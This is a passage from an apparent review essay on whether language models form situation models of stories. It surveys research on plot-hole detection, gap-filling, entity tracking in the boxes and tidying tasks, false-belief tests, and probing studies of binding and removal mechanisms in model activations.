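A reader with a model of a story should notice when the story contradicts itself. Arthur Conan Doyle, for instance, gave Dr Watson's war wound two different locations. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, produced contradictions like this to order:

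1. A language model divides a story into three acts and picks a fact from the first, such as a detail about a character.
2. It rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false.
3. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. Human readers check that the result really does contradict itself.

The test has 414 stories averaging about 730 words, and half of them contain a plot hole. Nine English students each judged part of a sample of 50 stories, and together they were right 76% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, matched their accuracy, but several other models did little better than chance.

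In a harder version, a reader who reports a plot hole must also point to the sentences that clash. People scored 68% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67%, while always answering that there is no plot hole scores 50%. A program that looked for contradictions by comparing the sentences two at a time scored 4%. Two sentences can seem to clash in isolation but make sense in the story, so finding a plot hole requires more than spotting a mismatch between statements.

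The students and the models got similar scores but made different mistakes. The students mostly overlooked things, while the models more often saw contradictions that weren't there. They took a character's bluff for an inconsistency, or miscounted how many characters were still alive. In one case, a character refused to try on any suit more than once and then tried on several suits, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked as a contradiction. That mistake looks like a reaction to the wording, since the character had agreed to try on each suit once.

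On 200 longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best model was right 61% of the time. It scored 53% for pointing out the clashing sentences, while always answering that there is no plot hole would score 51%. Letting a model reason for longer usually helped little and sometimes made its results worse. Sclar and colleagues give no human score for these stories, but the English students misjudged about a quarter of the shorter ones, even though they can surely follow a fairy tale. A model's errors on this test therefore may not mean that it can't follow the story.

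All these models date from early 2025 or before. More recent evidence comes from stories that models write. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that models still contradict themselves in long stories, most often about facts and the order of events. But these contradictions could come from poor planning or from a poor model of the story, so they are only indirect evidence about reading comprehension.

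### Gaps and summaries

A test can also require a system to fill in what a story leaves out. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences at a time from short stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles. They had 20 openly available models fill the 9,142 gaps, and another language model graded the results out of five.

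The best score was 4.02, from Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models. Llama 3.3 70B, which is 35 times larger, scored 3.71. The smaller model is unlikely to have understood the stories better, so the grades probably reflect something else, such as smooth and informative prose. When two people graded a sample of the same answers, they agreed least about whether an answer was consistent with the story, which is the part of the grade closest to comprehension. The study has no human answers to compare with the models', and none of the 20 models is among the strongest available in 2026.

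Summaries test comprehension differently, because the writer has to decide which events matter. In one story that Sclar and colleagues used, a dragon sleeps for a year until his brothers wake him, then chases a prince. A model's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon gave chase while apparently still asleep. A writer who was tracking why each event happened would be unlikely to leave out the dragon's waking.

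*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models emphasised the ends of the novels more than the human writers did. They may have lost track of earlier chapters, or their summaries may just have served a different purpose. As Sang and colleagues point out, summarising takes skills other than reading, so a poor summary is not clear evidence of poor comprehension.

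### Whether questions can ever be enough

A program could in principle pass any finite comprehension test by storing the answers. Correct answers alone therefore cannot rule out that a system passed without a situation model.

The objection is correct, but it matters less the more answers a system would have to store. Suppose a tester writes a new story with ten details that each have two options, such as whether a lantern is on or off. That gives 1,024 versions, and 20 questions about each would require 20,480 answers. A system that has never seen the story can't have stored them. To get them right, it needs some general way to work out how each detail affects each answer.

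If that method responds to every relevant change in the situation and is unaffected by changes in wording alone, it does what a situation model is supposed to do, even if a critic could still call it a collection of shortcuts. The tests of taxi routes in Manhattan used much the same standard of coherence.

The questions in a comprehension test have to differ in ways that would make different shortcuts fail. Adding more questions is not enough, because real shortcuts don't fail independently from one question to the next. If a shortcut had an even, independent chance of passing each variant group, it would pass 20 groups in a row only about once in a million attempts. But a system that always assumes the usual course of events will pass every question about a routine story, and a thousand more such questions would reveal nothing new.

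The stories should therefore be new, and some should depart from routine. The answers should also constrain one another. If Rover is in the yard, he is getting wet, and Allie can't be stroking him in the kitchen. A system that works out each answer separately will eventually give answers that can't all be true.

Dunietz and colleagues suggest going further with a "suspicious evaluator", a person who knows the usual shortcuts and rewords questions to expose them. The chess opponents that chose moves to provoke illegal replies similarly revealed weaknesses that ordinary tests had missed.

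No test described here has all these features. The pilot used questions about obvious facts and scored them by group, but its stories were already published. Karpinska and colleagues used mostly new novels and paired claims, but their readers wrote claims about whatever seemed worth asking about. Yu and colleagues used new episodes, but the episodes were about old books. A system without a situation model could probably do fairly well on any one of these tests.

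Passing a test with all of these features would show that a system can extract the information in a situation model and use it to answer questions, but not whether the system keeps that information as it reads or works it out again from the text for each question.

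## Whether language models keep track of people, objects and beliefs in a story

The simplest facts in a situation model include which people and things are in a story, where they are, and what each character knows about them. Researchers have tested language models on all of these, mostly with texts of a few sentences, short enough that a tester can be sure of every right answer. A model's apparent competence depends a great deal on how the tester asks the question.

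### Which things a story contains

After "Michael baked a cake", a writer can continue with "It was the best thing at the picnic." After "I doubt that Michael baked a cake", the same continuation is odd because there may be no cake. The reader adds a cake to their situation model only in the first case.

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on contrasts of this kind. They measured how probable each model found the sentence about the picnic (R) compared with a neutral sentence, "It's not a big deal" (N), which suits either context. The score after a context C is

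P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C))

and it should be higher when the context contains a cake. It was, for nearly every item, when the other context was that Michael didn't bake a cake, wanted to bake one or failed to bake one. With "I know" against "I doubt", the models did no better than chance. People's choices were mixed there too. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many people accepted "It is very noisy at night", apparently because they took the noise as a reason for the doubt.

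A model could pass most of this test just by associating "didn't" with remarks like "It's not a big deal". So Schuster and Linzen wrote harder items with two nouns, such as "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat." The next sentence can be "The shirt is blue" but not "The hat is blue." Each item had four versions, made by swapping the nouns and the order of the two clauses. People were nearly always right. GPT-3 beat chance on every contrast, but it was much less likely to get all four versions of an item right. For about half the items, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the same continuation in all four versions, regardless of which object existed. When GPT-3 wrote its own next sentence, about a fifth of its references were to things that didn't exist, such as a bag that Chris had failed to knit.

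Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, tested six models on more complicated sentences, including four from the Llama 3 family with up to 8 billion parameters. If it was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow, then he owned one, and the next sentence can be about the cow. But the two largest Llama models gave a sentence about the cow a higher probability after "The farmer didn't own a cow" than after the double negative. When the researchers added "in fact" to the start of the sentence about the cow, most models correctly gave it a higher probability after the double negative. But all six then also gave it a higher probability after "didn't own a cow" than after "owned a cow", while people's choices hardly changed.

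Part of this reversal may come from the measure, because the probability includes the words "in fact". Writers often use that phrase after a denial, so a model may have been reacting to it and not to the missing cow. Schuster and Linzen used their neutral sentence to guard against problems like this. The models were not always worse than people. They were more consistent in avoiding "It is a big one" after "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", which does not establish that there is a donkey.

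### The boxes task

To follow a story, a reader has to keep track of what happens to the objects in it. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) wanted a test of this that a system couldn't pass by copying the opening description or noticing a single word. An earlier set of texts about beakers of coloured liquid allowed both shortcuts. In 62.7% of cases the beaker's contents were the same as at the start, and in another 24.9% the beaker had become empty, which a system could infer from an instruction such as "drain".

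Their own texts describe seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects. Up to 12 instructions then put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 6 contains", and its answer counts as right only if it lists every object in the box and no others.

In one item, Box 0 holds a painting and Box 1 a bell throughout. The other boxes change like this:

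| Instruction | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 | Box 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical | disk, wire | glass, knife |
| Move the glass from 6 to 4 | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire | knife |
| Put the gift into 5 | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire, gift | knife |
| Move the guitar from 2 to 6 | empty | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
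| Put the milk into 4 | empty | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass, milk | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
| Remove the mirror and sheet from 3 | empty | egg | chemical, glass, milk | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |

Box 6 ends up containing the knife and the guitar. A system that copied the opening description would answer "the glass and the knife", and one that listed every object mentioned with Box 6 would name all three.

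GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and Flan-T5, a smaller Google model, mostly repeated the opening description. Of the three, only GPT-3.5 consistently did better than guessing among the objects mentioned with the box, and it was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to a box. Its accuracy fell towards the level of guessing when the instructions were less explicit, as in "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6". GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3.5, but it also made more errors as the changes added up.

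Training on computer code may explain why GPT-3.5 succeeded where GPT-3 failed. Kim and Schuster compared three versions of each model, and all the GPT-3.5 versions but none of the GPT-3 versions had trained on large amounts of code. Human feedback could not explain the difference, because one of the successful versions had not been trained on it. Code may help because a programmer has to keep track of the value of each variable for the program to work.

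OpenAI had published little about how its models differed, so Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared openly available models with versions trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, but made little difference to two other small models. Extra training on mathematics didn't help consistently, though most of the mathematics datasets were far smaller. An early Llama model without the extra training was right 98% of the time when nothing had happened to the box and 4% of the time when something had, so an average could easily mislead.

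Code is text too, so the failure of models trained mainly on prose is weaker support for the sceptics than it looks. In code, the next line often depends on the current state of something, so if models learn to track what helps them predict, code should teach them more about tracking than novels do. Prose also seems to have taught models something useful. T5, a small model trained mostly on ordinary text, learned the boxes task almost perfectly from examples, while an untrained copy of the same network learned little more than to answer that boxes were empty. But T5's accuracy dropped sharply when the test used different wording from the examples.

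Even good scores on the original task can hide a poor method. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models tend to suppress the name of a removed object everywhere instead of taking it out of one box. This works in the original task, where no two boxes contain the same kind of object. The researchers therefore wrote items in which it would fail, and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out:

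| Altered item | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box, then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

The item about the hat is a little unfair, because a person might also assume that the writer meant Box 3. The item about the pills doesn't have this problem. A reader who pictures two pills in two boxes and takes one away would know that the other is still there, but the larger model lost track of it more than a quarter of the time.

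### Stories about tidying a room

Tests that use numbered boxes are unlike ordinary reading, and people would struggle to follow 12 instructions without notes. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, tested people and models on short stories instead. In one story, Sophia is tidying her room. She puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. People and models are asked where the key is.

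The stories have five levels of complexity. At the first level, one object goes into one container, and at the second, the object then moves once. The third level has two objects and three containers, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth has four of each. People did only the first four levels, because a pilot study had shown that the fourth was already demanding.

Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In one task they typed where the object was, and in the other they chose between two options. For each task, the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50%, which left 41 people in the typing task and 43 in the other.

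| Task | Simplest stories | Fourth level | All four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the location | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| Choosing between two options | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

Each extra level of complexity cut the odds of a right answer by about a third. How recently the object had appeared made no significant difference. This suggests that people struggled because they had more things to track, not because more complex stories are longer and they had forgotten objects that appeared early on.

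The two-option task compared the probabilities that models gave to two continuations, such as Sophia later picking up the key from the box or from the basket. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In Pythia, an open family of models, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and it matched human accuracy at 410 million. Two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, scored close to 100% at every level of complexity in both tasks. Smaller models did worse on complex stories, as people did. From the simplest to the hardest stories, accuracy in OLMo 2, another open family, fell by 18 points at 1 billion parameters and by 7 points at 13 billion.

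Small models did much worse when they had to answer in words. After training to follow instructions, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chose the right continuation 78% of the time but answered only 55% of direct questions correctly. The 32-billion-parameter version answered 93.5% of the direct questions correctly. A model that answers a question wrongly may therefore still have the information.

Drożdż and Heilbron tested whether the models were relying on where such objects usually are, such as keys in boxes. They replaced the objects with invented words, such as "pothlard" for "postcard", or with improbable things, such as a volcano or silence being put into a drawer. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, by a factor of at least 10¹⁷ for the invented words, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original. This is strong evidence that they were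 using what happened in the story rather than general associations between objects and places.

The finding that models outperform people is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people answered from memory after reading under time pressure, while a model has the whole story in its input when it answers. Kim and Schuster argue that a fair comparison would let people reread, and report that they could easily solve the boxes task with the text in front of them. People in the newer study also missed more than a tenth of the questions about a single object in a single container, which looks more like inattention than a limit on what they can picture.

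### Why the two tasks gave such different pictures

A Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched people on the stories, while GPT-3, more than 400 times its size, failed the boxes task. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the boxes task is more like running a program than reading, so the earlier results may reflect its particular demands. They can't tell whether models need code to learn tracking, because both Pythia and OLMo 2 were trained on some.

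The questions also differ between the tasks. The stories come with a question about where an object is, and in every sample story the researchers provide, the last sentence to mention the object also names the container where it ends up, so a system can answer by finding that sentence. To list what is in Box 6, it has to combine the opening description with the removal of the glass and the arrival of the guitar. A model that could find a relevant sentence but not combine several would do well on the stories and badly on the boxes.

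Scoring widens the gap because a complete list counts as correct only if every item is right. If a model were right 80% of the time about each of the glass, the knife and the guitar, and its errors were independent, it would give the complete list for Box 6 only 51% of the time. The same model would look quite capable if it only had to choose between two places for the glass. In the sample stories at the two simplest levels, the wrong continuation also names more containers that the story hasn't mentioned, so a model might reject it just by preferring words already used.

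Asking about the basket in Sophia's story would be more revealing. As far as the reader knows, the basket is now empty, like the chest after you pick up the key. Testing this would require hardly any change to the stories.

Even perfect answers to such questions would cover only a small part of a situation model, leaving out time, causes and motives. Computer programs produced the texts for both tasks from templates. The stories use six names, 12 ordinary objects and four containers. Characters only pick objects up, put them down or move them, and they have little reason for what they do. The near-perfect scores show that models can find an object's location in short, plain texts, which is far more than sceptics would expect, but the tasks don't test whether models track the rest of the situation.

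### What characters believe

A character can be wrong about where an object is, so a system that tracks only the object's latest location will sometimes wrongly predict where the character will look. Psychologists developed the false-belief task to study how children understand other people's minds. In one version, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. When David comes back for the wine, he should look in the garage. In the control version, he watches Marta move it, so he should look in the fridge.

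Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave 192 such passages to Pythia and OLMo 2 models saved at different points in their training. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places as the next word. Pythia models of every size stayed at about chance, even the 12-billion-parameter model, which had located objects correctly in about 90% of the stories about tidying. OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had trained on more than ten times as much text as Pythia, did better than chance, but only late in training.

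The wording of the last sentence mattered more than what David had seen. From the accuracies that Rivière and colleagues report for the 13-billion-parameter model, averaged over its training, one can work out how often it favoured the wine's new place:

| Last sentence | David didn't see the move | David saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 32.5% | 50.3% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 70.5% | 78.1% |

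A perfect reader would score 0% in the left column and 100% in the right. What David saw shifted the model's answers by 8 to 18 points, while the choice of sentence shifted them by 28 to 38. Some of the effect of sentence choice may be reasonable, because when people write "David thinks", they often imply that David is mistaken. But that implication should matter little when the passage has just described David watching the wine go into the fridge.

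Rivière and colleagues also asked about basic facts of the scene. The model learned to identify where the wine was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it, before it learned to handle false beliefs, and it generally answered these factual questions more accurately. One would expect this order if a model needs to represent the scene before it can work out what someone has failed to notice. But when asked who had put the wine in its original place, the model tended to favour Marta, though it was David. Working out David's false belief from the events requires knowing that he left the wine in the garage.

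The researchers then asked where Marta would look. She moved the wine herself, so the correct answer is the fridge whether or not David was watching. Yet the model gave the garage a higher probability when David hadn't seen the move than when he had, as if Marta shared his false belief. It also leaned towards the garage when the sentence began "Marta thinks". The model had apparently learned that someone in such a story is likely to be mistaken, but not to keep reliable track of who.

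Later training to follow instructions improved the model's answers about David's false beliefs when the sentence avoided "thinks", but didn't remove the effect of the word. The model has 13 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the leading systems may well track David's and Marta's beliefs separately. A test would have to ask about both characters to show this, since a system can be right about David without having a separate record of what Marta knows.

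## Whether the situation is represented inside the model, and when

A system that correctly answers a question about David's wine or the contents of Box 6 might have updated a record of the scene with each sentence, or it might have worked out the answer from the text only when the question came. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers have to examine the network's internal activity.

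### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas did this in the study that the story of the key and the chest comes from. They used two small networks, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). Each has an encoder, which turns the text so far into a list of numbers for each token, and a decoder, which uses those lists to write a continuation. Both networks had already been trained on ordinary text, and the researchers trained them further on two specialised kinds of text.

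An Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers (e.g. "the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The network learns to predict the next instruction. A TextWorld text is the transcript of a computer-generated adventure game. It describes a room and the things in it, then alternates the player's actions with the game's responses. In both cases a program can supply the true state at every step.

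The researchers then froze the networks and trained a probe on the encoder's output. The probe has three parts:

1. One part turns a proposition, such as "the third beaker has 2 red", into a list of numbers by running the sentence through the same encoder.
2. Another selects the tokens where information about that thing might be. For a beaker, these are the words that describe it at the start of the text. In TextWorld, they are all mentions of the thing.
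3. A linear classifier compares the two and labels the proposition true or false, or in TextWorld possibly unknown, since the player may not have explored every room.

The choice of tokens in the second part makes this a demanding test. The words "the first beaker has 2 green" stay the same whatever happens to the beaker later. If the probe can recover the beaker's final contents from them, the encoder must have carried information from later instructions back to the opening description. Encoders like these can do this because they process each token using the words after it as well as those before.

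| | Beakers right | All seven beakers right | TextWorld things right | Whole TextWorld states right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5 without the specialised training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guessing that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guessing the most common state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

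The probe beat every baseline, and even without the specialised training, T5 did almost as well on individual beakers and objects. Most of what the probe picked up therefore came from learning to predict ordinary text, as we would expect on the model-building view. Whole states were much harder to get right. If a probe is right about each beaker 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all seven right only 13% of the time.

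Some facts were also harder to decode than others. In TextWorld, the probe of BART was wrong 0.5% of the time about whether something was locked, but 11.8% of the time about the direction from one room to another, even though the layout was the same in every game. Transcripts rarely describe the layout, so it usually has to be inferred from moves, as when the player types "go east" and arrives in the kitchen.

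To test whether the networks used this information, the researchers took two Alchemy texts that began the same way, but one ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They encoded both texts as lists of numbers, then replaced the part of the first encoding for the second beaker's description with the matching part of the other encoding. No text had produced this combination, but if the numbers represent what the beakers hold, it represents both beakers as empty, and the decoder should stop writing instructions that use either one.

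It mostly did. With the mixture, 75% of T5's next instructions suited a situation in which both beakers were empty, compared with 29% to 38% with the original encodings. For BART, the figure was 58%, compared with 16% to 20%.

### Most beakers never change

The objection to this study is that a probe can score well on Alchemy even if the model does not track the beakers' contents. In nearly seven-eighths of cases, the beaker either still held its initial contents or had been emptied. Kim and Schuster scored these cases separately and found that the probe was correct on 86.8% of them and 3.1% of the rest.

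In the remaining cases, a network has to combine the opening description with what happened later. In one example, the first beaker holds 1 unit of green, and someone pours in 3 units of red and mixes the result. The right answer is 4 units of brown. Getting it requires arithmetic and some knowledge of colours as well as tracking, so a network could fail here even if it had correctly tracked which beaker was poured into which. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that the set-up may be at fault.

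Their objection also weakens the evidence from the intervention. The researchers emptied both beakers by draining them, and a network can infer that a beaker is empty from the word "drain" alone. The experiment shows that T5 and BART represent emptiness and use that representation, but it doesn't show that they can represent a new amount. Still, emptiness is what a reader of the key story had to infer about the chest.

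The linear probe may also have missed some information. When Li and colleagues trained a whole decoder to write out the state from BART's encoding, it got all seven beakers right 53.5% of the time, against 7.6% for the linear probe. The information may have been there in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or the decoder, a capable network itself, may have done the last part of the computation. It can't have done all of it, because it scored zero with an untrained encoder.

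The thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that, on texts of this kind, tests of models' predictions gave different results from probes. It suggests that the models either don't represent the state or don't use it. Training a model on the true states alongside the text improved both its tracking and its writing, which would be surprising if it had already been tracking well.

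### How a network ties a property to its owner

Even when nothing in a situation changes, a network must track which facts apply to which person. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A network that recorded only which names and countries appeared could not determine where Bob lives.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that networks solve this with a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID. "Alice" and "France" get one tag, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get another. When the question mentions Bob, the network looks for the country whose tag matches his. The tag seems to be a list of numbers that the network simply adds to its representation of the word:

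activity at "Thailand" = numbers for Thailand + tag for the second pair

If that is right, subtracting one tag and adding the other should swap the pairs. The researchers estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts, then applied it to the two countries. LLaMA 30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as it would if the model now placed Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect, and swapping them on both the names and the countries restored the right answers. Adding random numbers instead had almost no effect.

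Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model from two families, though the models used another method for one question-answering task. Because the tag is attached to "Thailand", the experiment doesn't show whether the network represents Bangkok as it reads or only when someone asks about Bob's city.

The tags appear to follow the order in which a text introduces things. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used texts that put the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. They found a direction in the activity of Llama 2 7B along which the boxes lie roughly in the order they were mentioned. When they pushed the activity for Box Z a step in that direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and when they pushed it further, the model answered that it contained the map.

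Characters in a story have more than one property, so in April 2026 the same team extended the work to texts in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, report that the activity for the four cities forms a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. To stop the models from matching words, they asked questions by example (Sean goes with Perm, so what does Jose go with?). Llama 3 8B favoured "Berlin" most strongly when the activity for that word lay in the cell for the second person and the second relation, and less as the researchers moved it away. Disturbing the activity along the grid destroyed the model's accuracy, while disturbing it in random directions had little effect.

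Because binding is understood this well, probes can read out whole propositions. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) trains such probes on simple template sentences. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they recover that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist. They also work when the same facts appear in short stories or in Spanish, and when a hostile instruction or a gender stereotype leads the model to answer wrongly. This is good evidence for one part of the partial view, that a network can represent facts it doesn't use in its answers.

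The probe result is weaker evidence of a situation model. Feng and colleagues validated the probes in a closed world with a fixed list of possible properties, and the text states Greg's job, so a reader who remembered only what the text explicitly said would know it.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models of 12 to 27 billion parameters represent roles, such as who treated whom in a sentence about a doctor and a nurse. A probe of the full activity at the end of the sentence identified the roles 98% to 99% of the time. The study focused mainly on a small part of that activity, which other researchers had learned to translate into words in the hope of monitoring what a model is about to do. A probe of that part was right only 57% to 59% of the time, no better than a probe of a random part of the same size. Someone reading the translation might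 therefore learn that a doctor, a nurse and a treatment were involved, but not who treated whom.

When the researchers trained the probe on some pairs of words and tested it on another, such as a driver and a passenger, its accuracy at the same point in the sentence fell from 98% to 28%, well below chance. At the word for the person, its accuracy was 59% to 64%. So the probe had mostly learned something specific to doctors and nurses, and the study gives little evidence of a general representation of who acts on whom.

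Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, found network components that are more active the more story-like a text is. Removing them impaired performance on story completion and questions about narratives more than removing random components did, without comparable harm to performance on elementary science questions. These components are part of the model's general knowledge of how stories go and don't hold the facts of any one story.

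### One box at a time

The situation does not change in any of the binding experiments. Tang and colleagues returned to the boxes task, in which objects are put in and taken out, and asked when a network computes where the objects are.

If the model keeps a running record, its activity at the end of the text should contain the location of every object, whichever box the question is about. The researchers looked for these locations in the activity at the last word of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". For each of the 100 objects in their vocabulary, they trained a global probe to predict which of the seven boxes the object was in, if any, and a local probe to predict only whether it was in the box named in the sentence. Most of the 100 objects don't occur in a given text, so a probe could score well by always predicting that they were absent. The comparison therefore covers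 only objects mentioned in the text.

In Code Llama 13B, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. The networks represented the contents of the box in question, but apparently not those of the other six.

The models may have worked out each box's contents while reading and stored the result at the instruction that last affected the box. To check, the researchers trained probes on the box number in every instruction. Accuracy was 88% in Code Llama, but this overstates the probes' success, because most mentioned objects are not in the box. The probes found only 29% of the objects that were in it, and only 13% of those they reported were really there. At the final word, after the question, probes found 63% of the objects in the box,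 and 57% of those they reported were really there. Some information about the box's contents is therefore present at that point, though the probes still made many errors.

A third possibility is that the network processes the changes only after the question, in order, one layer after another. If so, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. But both became readable at around the same depth, even on items that the model answered correctly.

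So the network seems to gather the information it needs from across the text at once. Tang and colleagues traced this process for an object that someone puts into a box. Certain attention units link the object to the box number in the same instruction. When the question names Box 1, other units use earlier mentions of Box 1 to find where its objects appear in the text, and a last group copies the objects' names from those places. This resembles looking up locations in the text more than picturing a box and its contents.

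### The removal tag

An index can show what was put into a box but not what was taken out. If the text describes the jar being removed from Box 2, the network must not output "jar", even though the text has linked the two.

The researchers compared the scores the network gave each object with and without the sentence about removal. Oddly, adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects. It raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. The object also fell, though less far, when the sentence described its removal from a different box than the one in the question.

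A probe could detect the removal at both the word for the object and the box number in the instruction. When the researchers erased the signal at the word "jar", the network included the jar in its answers again. Erasing it at the box number made no difference. The signal that affects the answers marks the jar as removed but doesn't record which box it was removed from.

This shortcut never fails in the original boxes task. Tang and colleagues worked out from the mechanism where it would fail, and only then wrote the items about the hat, the two pills and the returning peach, which the models got wrong. Correctly predicting errors is better evidence than explaining them afterward. Erasing the tag in Code Llama also undid many of the errors. It recovered the missing object in 66% of the failures with the hat and 73% of those with the pills, but only 24% of those with the peach, where the network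 also has to represent that the peach came back after it left.

The main weakness of the study is that its models performed poorly on the version of the task it used. For boxes whose contents had changed, Code Llama gave the complete contents between 1% and 23% of the time, depending on the number of changes, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 26% to 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B reached up to 91% with two worked examples in the prompt, but the probes examined both models without examples. A model that is failing at a task is a poor choice for studying the representation needed to succeed at it. The finding that models suppress removed objects is better supported, since the suppression also appeared when the prompt included examples, and in several other models, including some that hadn't been trained on code.

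### Whether assembly on demand is enough

These results seem to conflict with the earlier study, in which the encoding of a beaker's description reflected what happened to the beaker later. This is partly because the two studies used different kinds of network. Tang and colleagues studied networks that, like most current language models, read strictly from left to right, so their activity at "Box 1" in the opening sentence can't change afterwards. T5 and BART, which the earlier study used, can revise it because they encode the whole text afresh after every instruction, but that isn't updating in the psychologists' sense either.

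Updating a representation of the situation as the text goes on helps a network little, because it can use its activity for every earlier token each time it predicts a word. Training doesn't reward working out the contents of all seven boxes when the next sentence will mention only one.

People don't keep a full record either, especially of where things are. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) observes that the world might be in too many possible states for models or people to maintain a probability for each. Someone who had just heard about seven boxes and 12 instructions would probably fail the global probe too.

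Human readers make some inferences before anyone asks a question, as the readers of the bonfire story did when they connected the water with the fire. Evidence from the boxes task suggests that a language model that has read a story but not yet been asked about it has something closer to a richly cross-referenced textbase, along with a way to derive parts of the situation from it. Once it is asked a question, it represents only the part of the situation that the question concerns. This is still a limited kind of situation model, because the contents of a box after several changes are a fact about the situation that the text never states.

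The timing by itself may not matter much. A more serious problem for the model-building view is that nothing makes the separate parts agree. If every answer came from one record, a pill could not be in Box 3 for one question and missing for the next. A network that assembles each answer separately, using a removal tag that does not depend on the box, can easily contradict itself in this way.

A network also can't leave an unlimited amount of work until the end, because it has a fixed number of layers. If each change depends on the result of the one before, a long enough chain won't fit into the processing of a single word. The boxes texts seldom test this limit, because every instruction names the objects it moves. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why the models didn't process the changes in order. "She tipped everything in the basket into the bag" doesn't name the objects, so a reader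 has to know what was in the basket to know what is now in the bag. GPT-3.5 did badly on instructions like that. Small networks trained specially to follow a series of rearrangements do combine the changes layer by layer, so the design permits it up to a point.

The negative results also depend on linear probes, which at first missed Othello-GPT's simple encoding of the board. The global probes covered only one word, while a record of seven boxes might be spread over many. The probes of individual instructions covered other places, but only in the final layer. We can reasonably conclude that these networks don't keep a complete, easily read record in the places where the researchers looked. The positive finding, that a removal tag with no box attached drives the answers, doesn't depend on a failure to find something.

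### Writing the situation down

All of this concerns networks that answer without first writing out intermediate steps. Many current systems do write out such steps, which then become part of the text they can refer back to.

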